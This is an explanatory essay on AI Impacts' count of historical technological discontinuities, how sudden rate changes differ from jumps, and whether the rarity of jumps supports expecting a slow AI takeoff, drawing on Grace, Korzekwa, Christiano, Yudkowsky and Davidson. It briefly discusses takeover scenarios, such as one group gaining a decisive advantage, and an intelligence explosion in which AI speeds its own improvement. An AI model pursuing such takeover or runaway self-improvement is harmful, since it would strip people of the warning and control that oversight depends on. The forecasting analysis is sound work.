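# Sudden changes in the rate of progress and the argument from rare discontinuities to slow AI takeoff

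## What did AI Impacts count, and how rare were the jumps?

A discontinuity in technological progress is a single advance that puts some measure of performance many years ahead of where its past rate of improvement would have put it. The first nuclear weapons are the usual example. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these events because they disagree about whether AI will reach and pass human-level ability in steps that each look much like the one before or in a sudden leap. The disagreement matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world, because a leap would come with little warning.

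In January 2015, the research group AI Impacts began investigating how often other technologies had advanced in sudden jumps. Grace (2015) argued that if AI arrives by the continuation of existing processes, the rate at which AI systems improve, or at which machines replace workers, is a useful guide to how far off human-level AI is. If progress is abrupt and uneven, those indicators are much less useful. In 2018, with only about five verified examples of jumps, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* already used their apparent rarity to argue against expecting one from AI (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). AI Impacts published the full count in 2020.

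### Jumps and rate changes

A trend, in what follows, is the record of the best value reached on one measure over time, such as the land speed record. Suppose that a record stands at 100 units and has been rising by two units a year. Here are three ways it might go on:

| Year | Old rate continues | Jump | Rate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 150 | 110 |
| 2 | 104 | 152 | 120 |
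| 6 | 112 | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 120 | 168 | 200 |

With the jump, one invention adds 50 units in a year. That much progress would have taken 25 years at the old rate, so it comes 24 years early. Afterwards the record goes back to gaining two units a year. With the rate change, the record gains ten units every year, and each year's gain comes only four years early. But the two records are level by year 6, and by year 10 the one with the rate change is 32 units higher.

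A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that puts a trend at least ten years ahead of where its past rate would have put it. A rate change is a sudden, lasting change in how fast a trend rises, with or without a jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps and noted rate changes only when it came across them. Land speed in the 1960s is hard to classify as one or the other. *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet-propelled record-breaker of 1964, and at 164 mph a year from then through 1965. No car was ever ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records, but four were 12 to 25 years ahead when the trend was drawn as several shorter lines.

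### How the researchers measured a jump

The investigation's main authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. They began by asking other people for examples of discontinuous progress, and in August 2015 AI Impacts (2015) offered a bounty of $50 to $500 for each good one. It already knew of two, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, plus a moderate one. Questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a search of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs brought in more. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts about ninety suggestions, and the team never started or never finished investigating around fifty of them. For the others it looked for measures it could find data on, often several for one invention, and ended up with 38 trends in some 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production and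 the slowing of light.

The size of a jump, in years, is then:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' own example, a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a record that stands still for a century and then jumps to where the old trend would have put it counts as a discontinuity of zero years.

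Estimating the past rate takes most of the judgement. The team treated each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it was very clearly something else (for an exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units). They used the average rate between two chosen data points rather than fitting a line to all of them. When a trend seemed to have entered a faster period, they started a new trend at the third point. The expected rate therefore rose only after two fast points in a row, and until then they measured each new record against the old, slow rate. As a result, a sharp enough change in rate can be counted as one or even two jumps.

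A jump of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and one of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher also judged by eye whether each earlier trend was good enough to extrapolate, since the size of a jump doesn't show this. A discontinuity counts as robust if the new point clearly departed from a well-formed trend, but not if the earlier record was so short, sparse or noisy that almost any new point might have missed the line.

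### What they found

The results are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in April 2020:

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, accounts for three of the 14 large robust discontinuities because the team tracked structure height in three overlapping ways. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the other nine events: the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George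 Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor from 1987.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest of them. Explosive power per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT around the year 800 to a little under twice that of TNT in 1942, which is less than two doublings in eleven centuries. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump of more than eleven further doublings. At the earlier rate of some 600 years per doubling, that was roughly 7,000 years of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other reasonable readings of the earlier trend still give more than 3,000. The same study found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. A ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 2014 prices, and the same energy from an early bomb cost about $17,000, even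 excluding development. The cost data show no sign of a jump, though they are thin and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, has a similar split. Until then, messages crossed the ocean by ship, and record ship speeds had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 in 1856, a fifth of a knot a year. The cable carried a short message at an effective speed of about 455 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts this as a 2,085-year discontinuity for a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so, as Grace points out, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed permanently within weeks, and eight years passed before a second one worked.

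### Rare compared with what?

AI Impacts examined only 38 trends and found ten jumps, and whether that makes them rare depends on the measure used. Each trend had an average of 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or about one every thousand years. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of all new data points, but they accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

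These figures are compatible because a large jump, by definition, adds at least a century's worth of progress at once. If such a jump happens once in a thousand years, it will account for roughly a tenth of the total progress.

For AI, the share of progress that came in jumps is arguably more relevant than the chance of a jump in any given year. The question is whether human-level ability will arrive in a jump, whenever that happens. Grace reads the 14% this way, as the chance that a given level of progress arose in a large robust discontinuity. That chance, about one in seven, is much less reassuring than the yearly chance of one in a thousand.

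The frequency of jumps that AI Impacts found is probably too high for technology in general, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The team therefore offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that the search favoured advances with a clear numerical measure of progress, which might bias the frequencies in either direction.

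The bound is also loose because many of the older records have gaps, and a gap can make a rate change look like a jump. In the invented trend above, the faster record never jumps more than four years ahead in any one year. If only the measurements from year 0 and year 10 survived, the formula would give (200 − 100) / 2 − 10, a 40-year discontinuity. Gaps may also explain the five jumps in European book production, where the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a leap of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects this is only because it does not know what came before them. It did not count any of these jumps as robust.

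The choice of trend curve can matter as much as the data. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships used for comparison had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a fixed date. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, and none of the warships' own jumps remain when they are measured against it.

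Measuring jumps in years also creates a bias in the opposite direction, because the faster a field is already moving, the larger an advance must be to qualify. If car speeds are rising by 1.8 mph a year, a car must beat expectations by 18 mph to make a ten-year jump, but if they are rising by 164 mph a year, it must beat them by 1,640 mph, about twice the speed of sound. An advance in a fast-moving field can therefore change a great deal in practice and still not count, which is a real limitation when applying the results to AI.

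Grace acknowledges that much of the data is unreliable and that she used her own judgement to decide which jumps were robust. She would not be surprised if a closer look changed the list of ten by an event or two, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Why Grace changed her mind

Grace said in 2020 that the count had made discontinuities, especially large ones, seem "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Most of the early suggested examples had turned out not to be discontinuous, and she had taken this as a sign that few discontinuities existed. Korzekwa also describes how someone would suggest a famous invention, and the team would then find lesser-known advances just before it that shrank or removed the supposed leap. For example, argon flashes, in which the shock from an explosive charge makes the gas glow intensely,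 preceded the laser by nearly two decades. But better suggestions came in later, and the team also found many jumps where it was not especially looking for them. Grace concluded that the deliberate search had not been very effective.

Her other reason is that the systematic method finds many cases that do not look remarkable at a glance. This reason is weaker, because the cases it adds are mostly non-robust discontinuities, and Grace is unsure how much those matter. Her first reason does not depend on it. In 2015, after months of soliciting examples, the group knew of two good ones. Five years later it had ten, from a fraction of the suggestions it had received.

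The jumps were also very unevenly spread. Of the 88, 73 occurred in the 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features. A product feature is a desirable characteristic of a usable object that is far from being its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

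A single feature might jump because someone who wants it badly enough can sacrifice everything else to get it. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Narrow measures can also hide progress until it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the distance without stopping. When one did in 1919, the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

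Jumps were rarer in measures closer to an activity's purpose. Six trends in overall product performance, such as the weight of cotton one worker could gin in a day, had two discontinuities in total, and the three trends that came nearest to measuring value for money had none. These numbers are small, and value is hard to measure, so researchers may have missed jumps there. Features are easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to choose them and to find jumps in them. Still, the general ability of an AI system is more like overall performance than like a single feature such as a ship's length. If jumps in overall performance are still rarer in a more balanced sample, 14% is too high a starting point for AI as well.

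## Are sudden rate changes commoner than jumps?

Several of AI Impacts' case studies contain trends that abruptly became steeper, so it would be easy to conclude that technologies often speed up and only rarely jump. The published tally doesn't show this. Grace found "at a glance" that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp rate change at least once, which is fewer than had a jump:

| What the trend had at least once | Trends, out of 38 |
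| --- | --- |
| Any discontinuity | 20 |
| A robust discontinuity | 16 |
| A relatively sharp rate change | 15 |
| A large robust discontinuity | 12 |

Sharp rate changes occurred in 15 trends, more than the 12 with a large robust discontinuity but fewer than the 20 with any discontinuity. In 14 of the 15, at least one sharp rate change coincided with a discontinuity. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity had a sharp rate change, compared with at most one of the 18 without. If rate changes were a separate and much more common kind of event, more of those 18 trends should have had one.

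Grace warns that she had not measured this carefully and that someone should check it before relying on it. Her tally also counts trends rather than individual rate changes. AI Impacts found 88 separate discontinuities but does not appear to have published a count of separate rate changes. Land speed alone had several, so the total is probably above 15, though nobody seems to know by how much.

It would be even higher if slowdowns counted. AI Impacts notes on its wiki that the land speed record plateaued for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. These plateaus take up 63 years of a series covering about a century, and they involve at least five stops and restarts.

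### The best case for rate changes

A better argument for the claim is that many of the measured jumps may only be the start of a steeper trend. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, and Grace thinks a change in the growth rate is often "the more basic thing going on". She says this about land speed and the Egyptian pyramids. In her data, the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to 13. Egyptian builders then raised it to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids in about a century. AI Impacts counts the first two, Djoser and Meidum, as separate discontinuities, but they could be early points on one steep trend.

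That trend did not last. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. And Djoser's pyramid, at 62.5 metres, was almost five times as tall as any earlier structure in the data, which is a jump in the ordinary sense.

The choice of trends may also have left out some rate changes. Because the search was for jumps, a technology that merely began to improve faster was less likely to be noticed. A random sample, which nobody has taken, might therefore contain relatively more rate changes.

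Research outside AI Impacts does not settle the question. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites 2005 work by Sood and Tellis, in which the performance of 14 technologies in four markets rose in steps separated by periods of limited improvement. But *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that performance improves exponentially over the long run and that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities. It argues that a large gain between two measurements is to be expected when a field is improving quickly and many data points are missing.

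### How a faster rate can register as a jump

The same problem makes it hard to separate rate changes from jumps in AI Impacts' data. Suppose that a record has been rising by r0 units a year and that, just after the latest record, the rate increases to r1. The next record comes t years later, so it is higher by r1 × t units. At the old rate, that gain would have taken r1 × t / r0 years. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the t years that actually passed, which leaves:

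discontinuity = t × (r1 / r0 − 1)

An increase in the rate of progress from r0 to r1, without any jump, is measured as a discontinuity of more than ten years whenever the gap between records is longer than 10 / (r1 / r0 − 1) years. For an exponential trend, r1 / r0 is the old doubling time divided by the new one.

The table applies this to rates from AI Impacts' case studies and, for telecommunications, from Korzekwa. The results are only illustrations, since they assume the rate changed immediately after a record and then held steady.

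| Measure | Old rate | New rate | Gap that gives a ten-year "jump" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | about 6 weeks |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | about 9 months |
| Flight airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | about 17 months |
| Telecommunications performance | doubling every 6 years | doubling every 2 years | 5 years |
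| Book production | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | about 7 years |

Telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, began improving faster when fibre optics arrived. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in it, so this looks like a rate change without a jump. But Korzekwa is unsure of this, because a smoothly accelerating curve also fits the whole record of more than 150 years.

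The formula also makes the overlap in Grace's tally less surprising. When records are years apart, a sharp rate change will usually count as a discontinuity even if nothing jumped. Grace suggests that a jump may signal a much greater chance of further fast progress, but the overlap is weak evidence for this because it comes partly from the method. Counting only robust discontinuities doesn't solve the problem, because the first fast record after a long, even trend will look like a clear departure from that trend.

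An opposite effect hides fast progress, because once AI Impacts had adopted a faster trend, a new record had to beat the new rate to count as a discontinuity. In superconductors, for example, the last discontinuity it lists is a material from 1987 that superconducts at 105 kelvin. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. That 20-kelvin rise would have taken nearly 50 years at the original rate, but AI Impacts does not list it as a discontinuity.

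### Sorting the cases

One way to tell a sudden rate change from a jump is to estimate how large an apparent jump the faster rate alone would have produced over the same gap.

Airspeed had a real jump by this test. The record stood at 822 mph from August 1955 until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, reached 1,132 mph in March 1956. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* gives an average gain of 129 mph a year from the record before the Fairey Delta 2 until 1965, a period that includes the jump. At that rate, seven months would have added about 75 mph, but the record rose by 310. AI Impacts measures the jump as 19 years of progress, and Grace judges it robust.

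The record for the highest superconducting temperature also jumped. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a threshold temperature, and theory in the early 1980s appeared to rule out thresholds much above 30 kelvin. A new class of ceramics raised the record to 35 kelvin in 1986 and to 93 kelvin the next year. One year of progress at the faster rate of 5.7 kelvin per year would have counted as a discontinuity of about 13 years, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the actual discontinuity at 140 years.

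Grace regards this as a striking case of a technology that brought a new rate of progress more than a jump, but the later figures don't fit that very well. The record reached about 125 kelvin in 1988 and was only a little above 130 in 1993, a gain of one or two kelvin a year. That is still several times the rate before 1986, but most of the progress came in a two-year burst.

Land speed supports the claim better. Its four discontinuities appear only against the shorter trend lines, and they are small in practical terms. At 1.8 mph a year, a car 12 years ahead of the trend is only about 22 mph faster than expected. AI Impacts also found that the first jet-propelled car was neither a discontinuity nor part of the faster period that followed. The change in rate is much more obvious than any jump. But the earlier rate was so low partly because the record had been on a plateau since 1939. The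 record was on another plateau by 1970.

Book production is an example of a faster rate that lasted. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* estimates that output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards, up to 1800. If the faster rate had begun in 1400, the next data point, for 1500, would have been 142 years ahead of the old trend without a jump. AI Impacts measured 180 years, so the rate change could account for most of that lead.

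But the early data are poor. The historians who compiled them had to apply many corrections to a sample of surviving manuscripts. They also found that the numbers of universities and monasteries, together with urbanisation, explain almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person. The old trend is therefore not a good measure of how fast book-copying technology was improving.

The largest lasting change was in the intensity of artificial light, although the published figures conflict. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives average growth of about 0.4% a year from 424 BC to 1943 and about 190% a year from 1943 to 2008. Growth of 190% a year would multiply intensity by about 10^30 over those 65 years. But the same study puts the most intense lasers only a factor of 10^16 above the argon flash of 1943, which would need growth of about 76% a year. Grace gives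 the growth rate as 90%, which is much closer and would multiply intensity by about 10^18. The 190% is probably a mistake for multiplying by 1.9 each year.

Even at 76% a year, progress was vastly faster than before, but AI Impacts found only one jump, the argon flash. It was worth about a thousand years of progress at the old rate of 0.4% a year, which is roughly a 50-fold gain. The researchers then adopted a new trend starting from an arc lamp of 1936, which treated the same gain as seven years' progress, or about 75% a year. To be ten years ahead of this trend, a light had to be more than 200 times as intense as expected, compared with only 4% more intense under the old one. Lasers therefore produced no jumps. The researchers changed the trend again at 1961 and measured later lasers against the first laser, from 1960.

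The change may also have been less sudden than these averages imply. Growth of 0.4% a year means doubling about every 170 years, but Korzekwa puts the average doubling time between 1800 and 1945 at about ten years. At that rate, the argon flash was only about 50 years early. He puts the doubling time at six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented. Growth in light intensity therefore seems to have sped up at least twice. Grace leaves open whether many of the apparently abrupt rate changes in her data were gradual.

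### Why progress speeds up

Korzekwa suggests that progress often speeds up after a major advance because the first version of a new technology is usually terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the spot of light from the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. To make something work at all, designers concentrate on the few properties that matter most and neglect the rest, which leaves many improvements that are easy to find. Once people are using the device, they also learn more quickly what to change. Similarly, as manufacturers make more units of a new product, each unit takes less time and money to make, and the early reductions are typically large. This pattern is called an experience curve.

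Atlantic travel fits this account. The average speed of a crossing doubled over roughly 300 years of sail, again in about 50 years of steam, and twice more in less than 40 years of flight. The yield of nuclear weapons also grew quickly, from 25 kilotons to 25 megatons in under ten years, although the first weapon was already far from useless. Korzekwa attributes its usefulness to the Manhattan Project's need to make a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, which forced its engineers to solve many practical problems before their first test.

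He doubts that easy improvements can explain increases that last for decades, such as those in steamship speeds and telecommunications. General economic growth may have contributed to these increases. Computer hardware is an obvious counterexample to the whole pattern. Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and related hardware trends have stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in technology.

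Korzekwa had not rigorously tested the four patterns in his essay, and he considered this one less robust than the one about the poor quality of first versions. He thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong.

A record can also speed up without any individual technology improving faster. Suppose two methods each improve steadily, and the one improving more slowly holds the record. When the other overtakes it, the record starts rising at the faster method's rate, but it doesn't jump.

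The record does jump if something keeps a faster-improving method from counting until it is already well ahead. This happened when rockets overtook aircraft as the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the record goes from 288 knots, for a 1945 aircraft, to about 10,000 knots, for the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, a discontinuity of around 500 years. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, but their speed did not count towards the record until they could cross the ocean.

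A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Grace roughly calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The first missile that could make the trip therefore had to break the record by a factor of more than 20. Progress did not speed up after the jump, since AI Impacts believes that modern missiles are not much faster than the early ones may have been. Grace thinks that someone who followed rockets separately from planes could plausibly have predicted the jump.

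## Does the rarity of jumps make a slow takeoff likely?

The argument that AI will arrive gradually because jumps are rare has four steps:

1. Large jumps are rare in technology generally.
2. Nobody has shown that AI is an exception.
3. So a large jump near human-level AI is unlikely.
4. So takeoff will be gradual and predictable.

AI Impacts made the first three claims in 2018. After verifying about five jumps, it called their base rate "extremely low", and it found no convincing reason to treat AI differently, though it considered the question open. It did not make the fourth claim, writing only that a jump would make some outcomes more likely, such as one group gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that this outcome arguably requires a large jump. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that someone could take over the world "without a step change in anything",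 though she thought this less likely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to the fourth claim. He predicts that the performance of AI systems will grow relatively continuously and predictably, but he doesn't derive this from AI Impacts' count. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since 2008 that takeoff will be extremely fast. In the debate, Christiano mainly argues that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. Alexander himself adds Grace's examples of smooth progress in support. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

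So nobody seems to assert every step of the argument. But the last step is tempting because a slow takeoff would give people time to notice what was happening, test weaker systems and prepare.

### How common are jumps in a fairer sample?

AI Impacts (2015) searched specifically for jumps, so its count can't show how common they are in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this by reading about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the list. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' tests for a large robust discontinuity, the figure would be four in 50, or roughly 10%. He raised this estimate to 30% for AI, but admits that the adjustment was not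 principled.

Even 10% is hard to call extremely low, but it rests on loose judgements. Some of the big cases are inventions that did something nobody could do before, such as the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. AI Impacts excludes such first steps from zero. Sempere also counted the MOSFET, the transistor that made modern chips possible, although early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors and computing per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate. He suspects that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many.

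An AI Impacts researcher replied that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. The rate for any single technology would then be lower. When Sempere split his list into broad and narrow categories, he found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, though medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group.

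These percentages also cover a technology's whole history, whereas the argument about AI concerns the period near human level. Sempere guessed that if AI does have a large robust jump, it has about a 2% chance of happening in any given year. Combined with his 30%, that gives a little over 5% for any particular decade. Like the yearly rate in AI Impacts' data, this is probably too low for the period near human level, because a jump could be what brings AI to that level.

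Another commenter thought the distinction nearly useless for AI risk, because a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. This commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown in small steps, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

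### Ten years is a very large jump in a fast trend

As with car speeds, a jump of ten years' progress is harder to achieve when the trend is fast, and for AI the effect could be extreme. If some measure of AI ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a single advance would have to multiply the measure by 2^30, about a billion, to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A large one would take 300 doublings, a factor of about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

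In such a measure, even a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons made, a little over 11 doublings, would equal less than four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

For a trend this fast, the claim that a large jump is unlikely is almost certainly true but almost uninformative. The historical record shows how often slow-moving trends jumped ahead by decades' worth of progress, but it provides much less evidence about how often a fast-moving field jumps ahead by a factor of ten or a hundred, which might be enough to matter.

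Measuring jumps in years is still reasonable for some purposes. This measure normally grows eightfold in a year, so it would make little sense to count every eightfold gain as a jump. An overnight gain of that size gives people one year less warning. But if they expected to have two years to prepare, losing one is serious, and a ten-year threshold would not count it as a jump.

### Is AI an exception?

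AI Impacts considered eleven arguments for expecting a jump from AI in particular. One is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes despite the short evolutionary distance between them. AI Impacts and Christiano both argue that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, such as science. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should find easy gains as they go rather than all at once. Yudkowsky answers, as Alexander reports it, that evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping hand axes, and they turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants. He thinks generality might bring a similar surprise in AI.

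Another argument is that once developers have one human-level AI, they can quickly run many copies of it. AI Impacts replied that the copies would usually replace copies of slightly worse software, as happens when someone releases a better audio player. Copying can therefore amplify a jump, but it's hard to see how it could create one.

Several of the other replies depend on the base rate, so the second step of the argument partly restates the first. For example, some people think intelligence might come from one simple algorithm, which researchers could discover all at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things before and that jumps are rare anyway. It gave a similar answer to the point that a machine able to match humans at everything would already be far better than them at some things. If jumps are more common than AI Impacts believed in 2018, as Grace later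 concluded, these replies become weaker too.

### Fast progress without a jump

One of the eleven arguments concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. This could look much like a discontinuity to people watching, but AI Impacts noted that it "would not strictly be" one, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. The rarity of jumps is therefore no evidence against an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts answered this argument separately, saying that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to become a dominant force in the world.

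This reply has much less evidence behind it than the claim about jumps, since AI Impacts gave no count of feedback loops. At least one loop may have become dominant. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* points out that economic growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. Some economic models explain this by a loop in which more ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. AI that could do research might complete the loop without more people. But even a powerful loop can stall, since output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up.

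AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Tom Davidson has since built a quantitative model. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, it predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It also predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. Davidson himself gives a probability of about 25% to a takeoff of under a year and 80% to one of under ten years, but warns that these numbers are not robust.

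A takeoff is continuous if no AI system is a large jump ahead of the one before, and it can be continuous at any speed. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely. AI that speeds up research slightly should come before AI that speeds it up enormously, so the pace of progress would rise steadily before AI reaches human level instead of changing suddenly when it gets there. If the remaining research is equally hard either way, it will be finished sooner if AI starts helping early than if it starts helping only at human level.

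### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Sources define a "slow" takeoff differently. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts quotes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, gradual improvement over months or years counts as slow.

Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows roughly 3% a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year. So even a slow takeoff requires growth to become more than six times as fast, and that increase could easily be sudden, though the definition doesn't require it to be.

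A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple way to see this. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 81 units:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 82 | |
| 1 | 3 | 84 | 2% |
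| 2 | 9 | 90 | 7% |
| 3 | 27 | 108 | 20% |
| 4 | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| 5 | 243 | 324 | 100% |

Total output doubles in year 5. It almost doubled over the previous four years, and would have more than doubled if human output had also grown at 3% a year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although growth went from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. Neither case contains a jump, and AI output grows at a constant rate in both.

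The real economy is more complicated than this, since human and AI work are not perfect substitutes. Past growth does not rule out a fast takeoff either. AI Impacts found precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC for a fast takeoff, defined as output doubling over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. However, estimates of output from that time are mostly estimates of population.

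### What a rate change does to a forecast

Jumps and rate changes also cause different kinds of forecasting error. Suppose that a measure has been doubling every seven months and a forecaster expects this to continue. In one case, a single advance puts the measure 18 months ahead, and it then goes back to its old rate. In the other, there is no jump, but the doubling time falls to four months. The table shows how many times the measure has multiplied since the change:

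| Years since the change | Forecast | After the jump | After the rate change | Months ahead after the rate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 64 | 64 | 18 |
| 3 | 35 | 210 | 512 | 27 |
| 4 | 116 | 689 | 4,096 | 36 |

The jump leaves the forecast wrong by a constant 18 months, which the forecaster can correct by shifting the whole line, whereas the rate change adds nine months of error every year. After two years, both measures have grown 64-fold instead of the predicted 11-fold, but after four years the one with the faster rate is about six times higher than the one that jumped.

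Once forecasters adopt the four-month doubling time, their error stops growing. But a rate change takes longer to recognise than a jump, which is obvious at once. Six months after this change, the measure is only four and a half months ahead of the old trend, which could easily be noise. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time may also keep falling, so each new estimate is soon out of date.

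### Would there be warning anyway?

One reply from people who expect gradual progress is that abrupt changes in narrow measures may average out in broad ones. Grace expects the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, which should be jumpier than that of transport as a whole. But she notes that this fails when a fast-improving narrow trend overtakes the broad record. The economy in the table above behaves similarly. Averaging does little to smooth out a component that grows much faster than the rest and can become most of the total.

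People also tend to work harder towards valuable goals before anyone reaches them. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers whose bullets travel at only 100 metres a second would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, the buyer gets a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money barely jumps, even though bullet speed does.

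AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well supported it is. Its best example is nuclear weapons, which were a huge leap in explosive power but did not clearly lower its cost. The example is not very comforting, because the weapons' power is what made them dangerous. Similarly, an AI system that costs as much as it earns could still be dangerously capable.

A better reply is that a faster-improving method usually starts out worse than the existing one, so observers can watch it catch up, as they could have with rockets and aircraft. The objection is that a method that is still worse gets little money or attention. Early cars were poor substitutes for horses, and someone who had invested in horses could ignore cars for years. Neglect also leaves many easy improvements undone, so progress may speed up further when the method overtakes the old one and everyone switches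 to it.

Gradualists answer that investors put money into important fields well before the crossover, citing solar power, digital computers and deep learning. This argument is fairly convincing for AI as a whole, which already attracts enormous investment, but less convincing for a new approach within AI, which a small group could develop while most of the money goes to the leading method.

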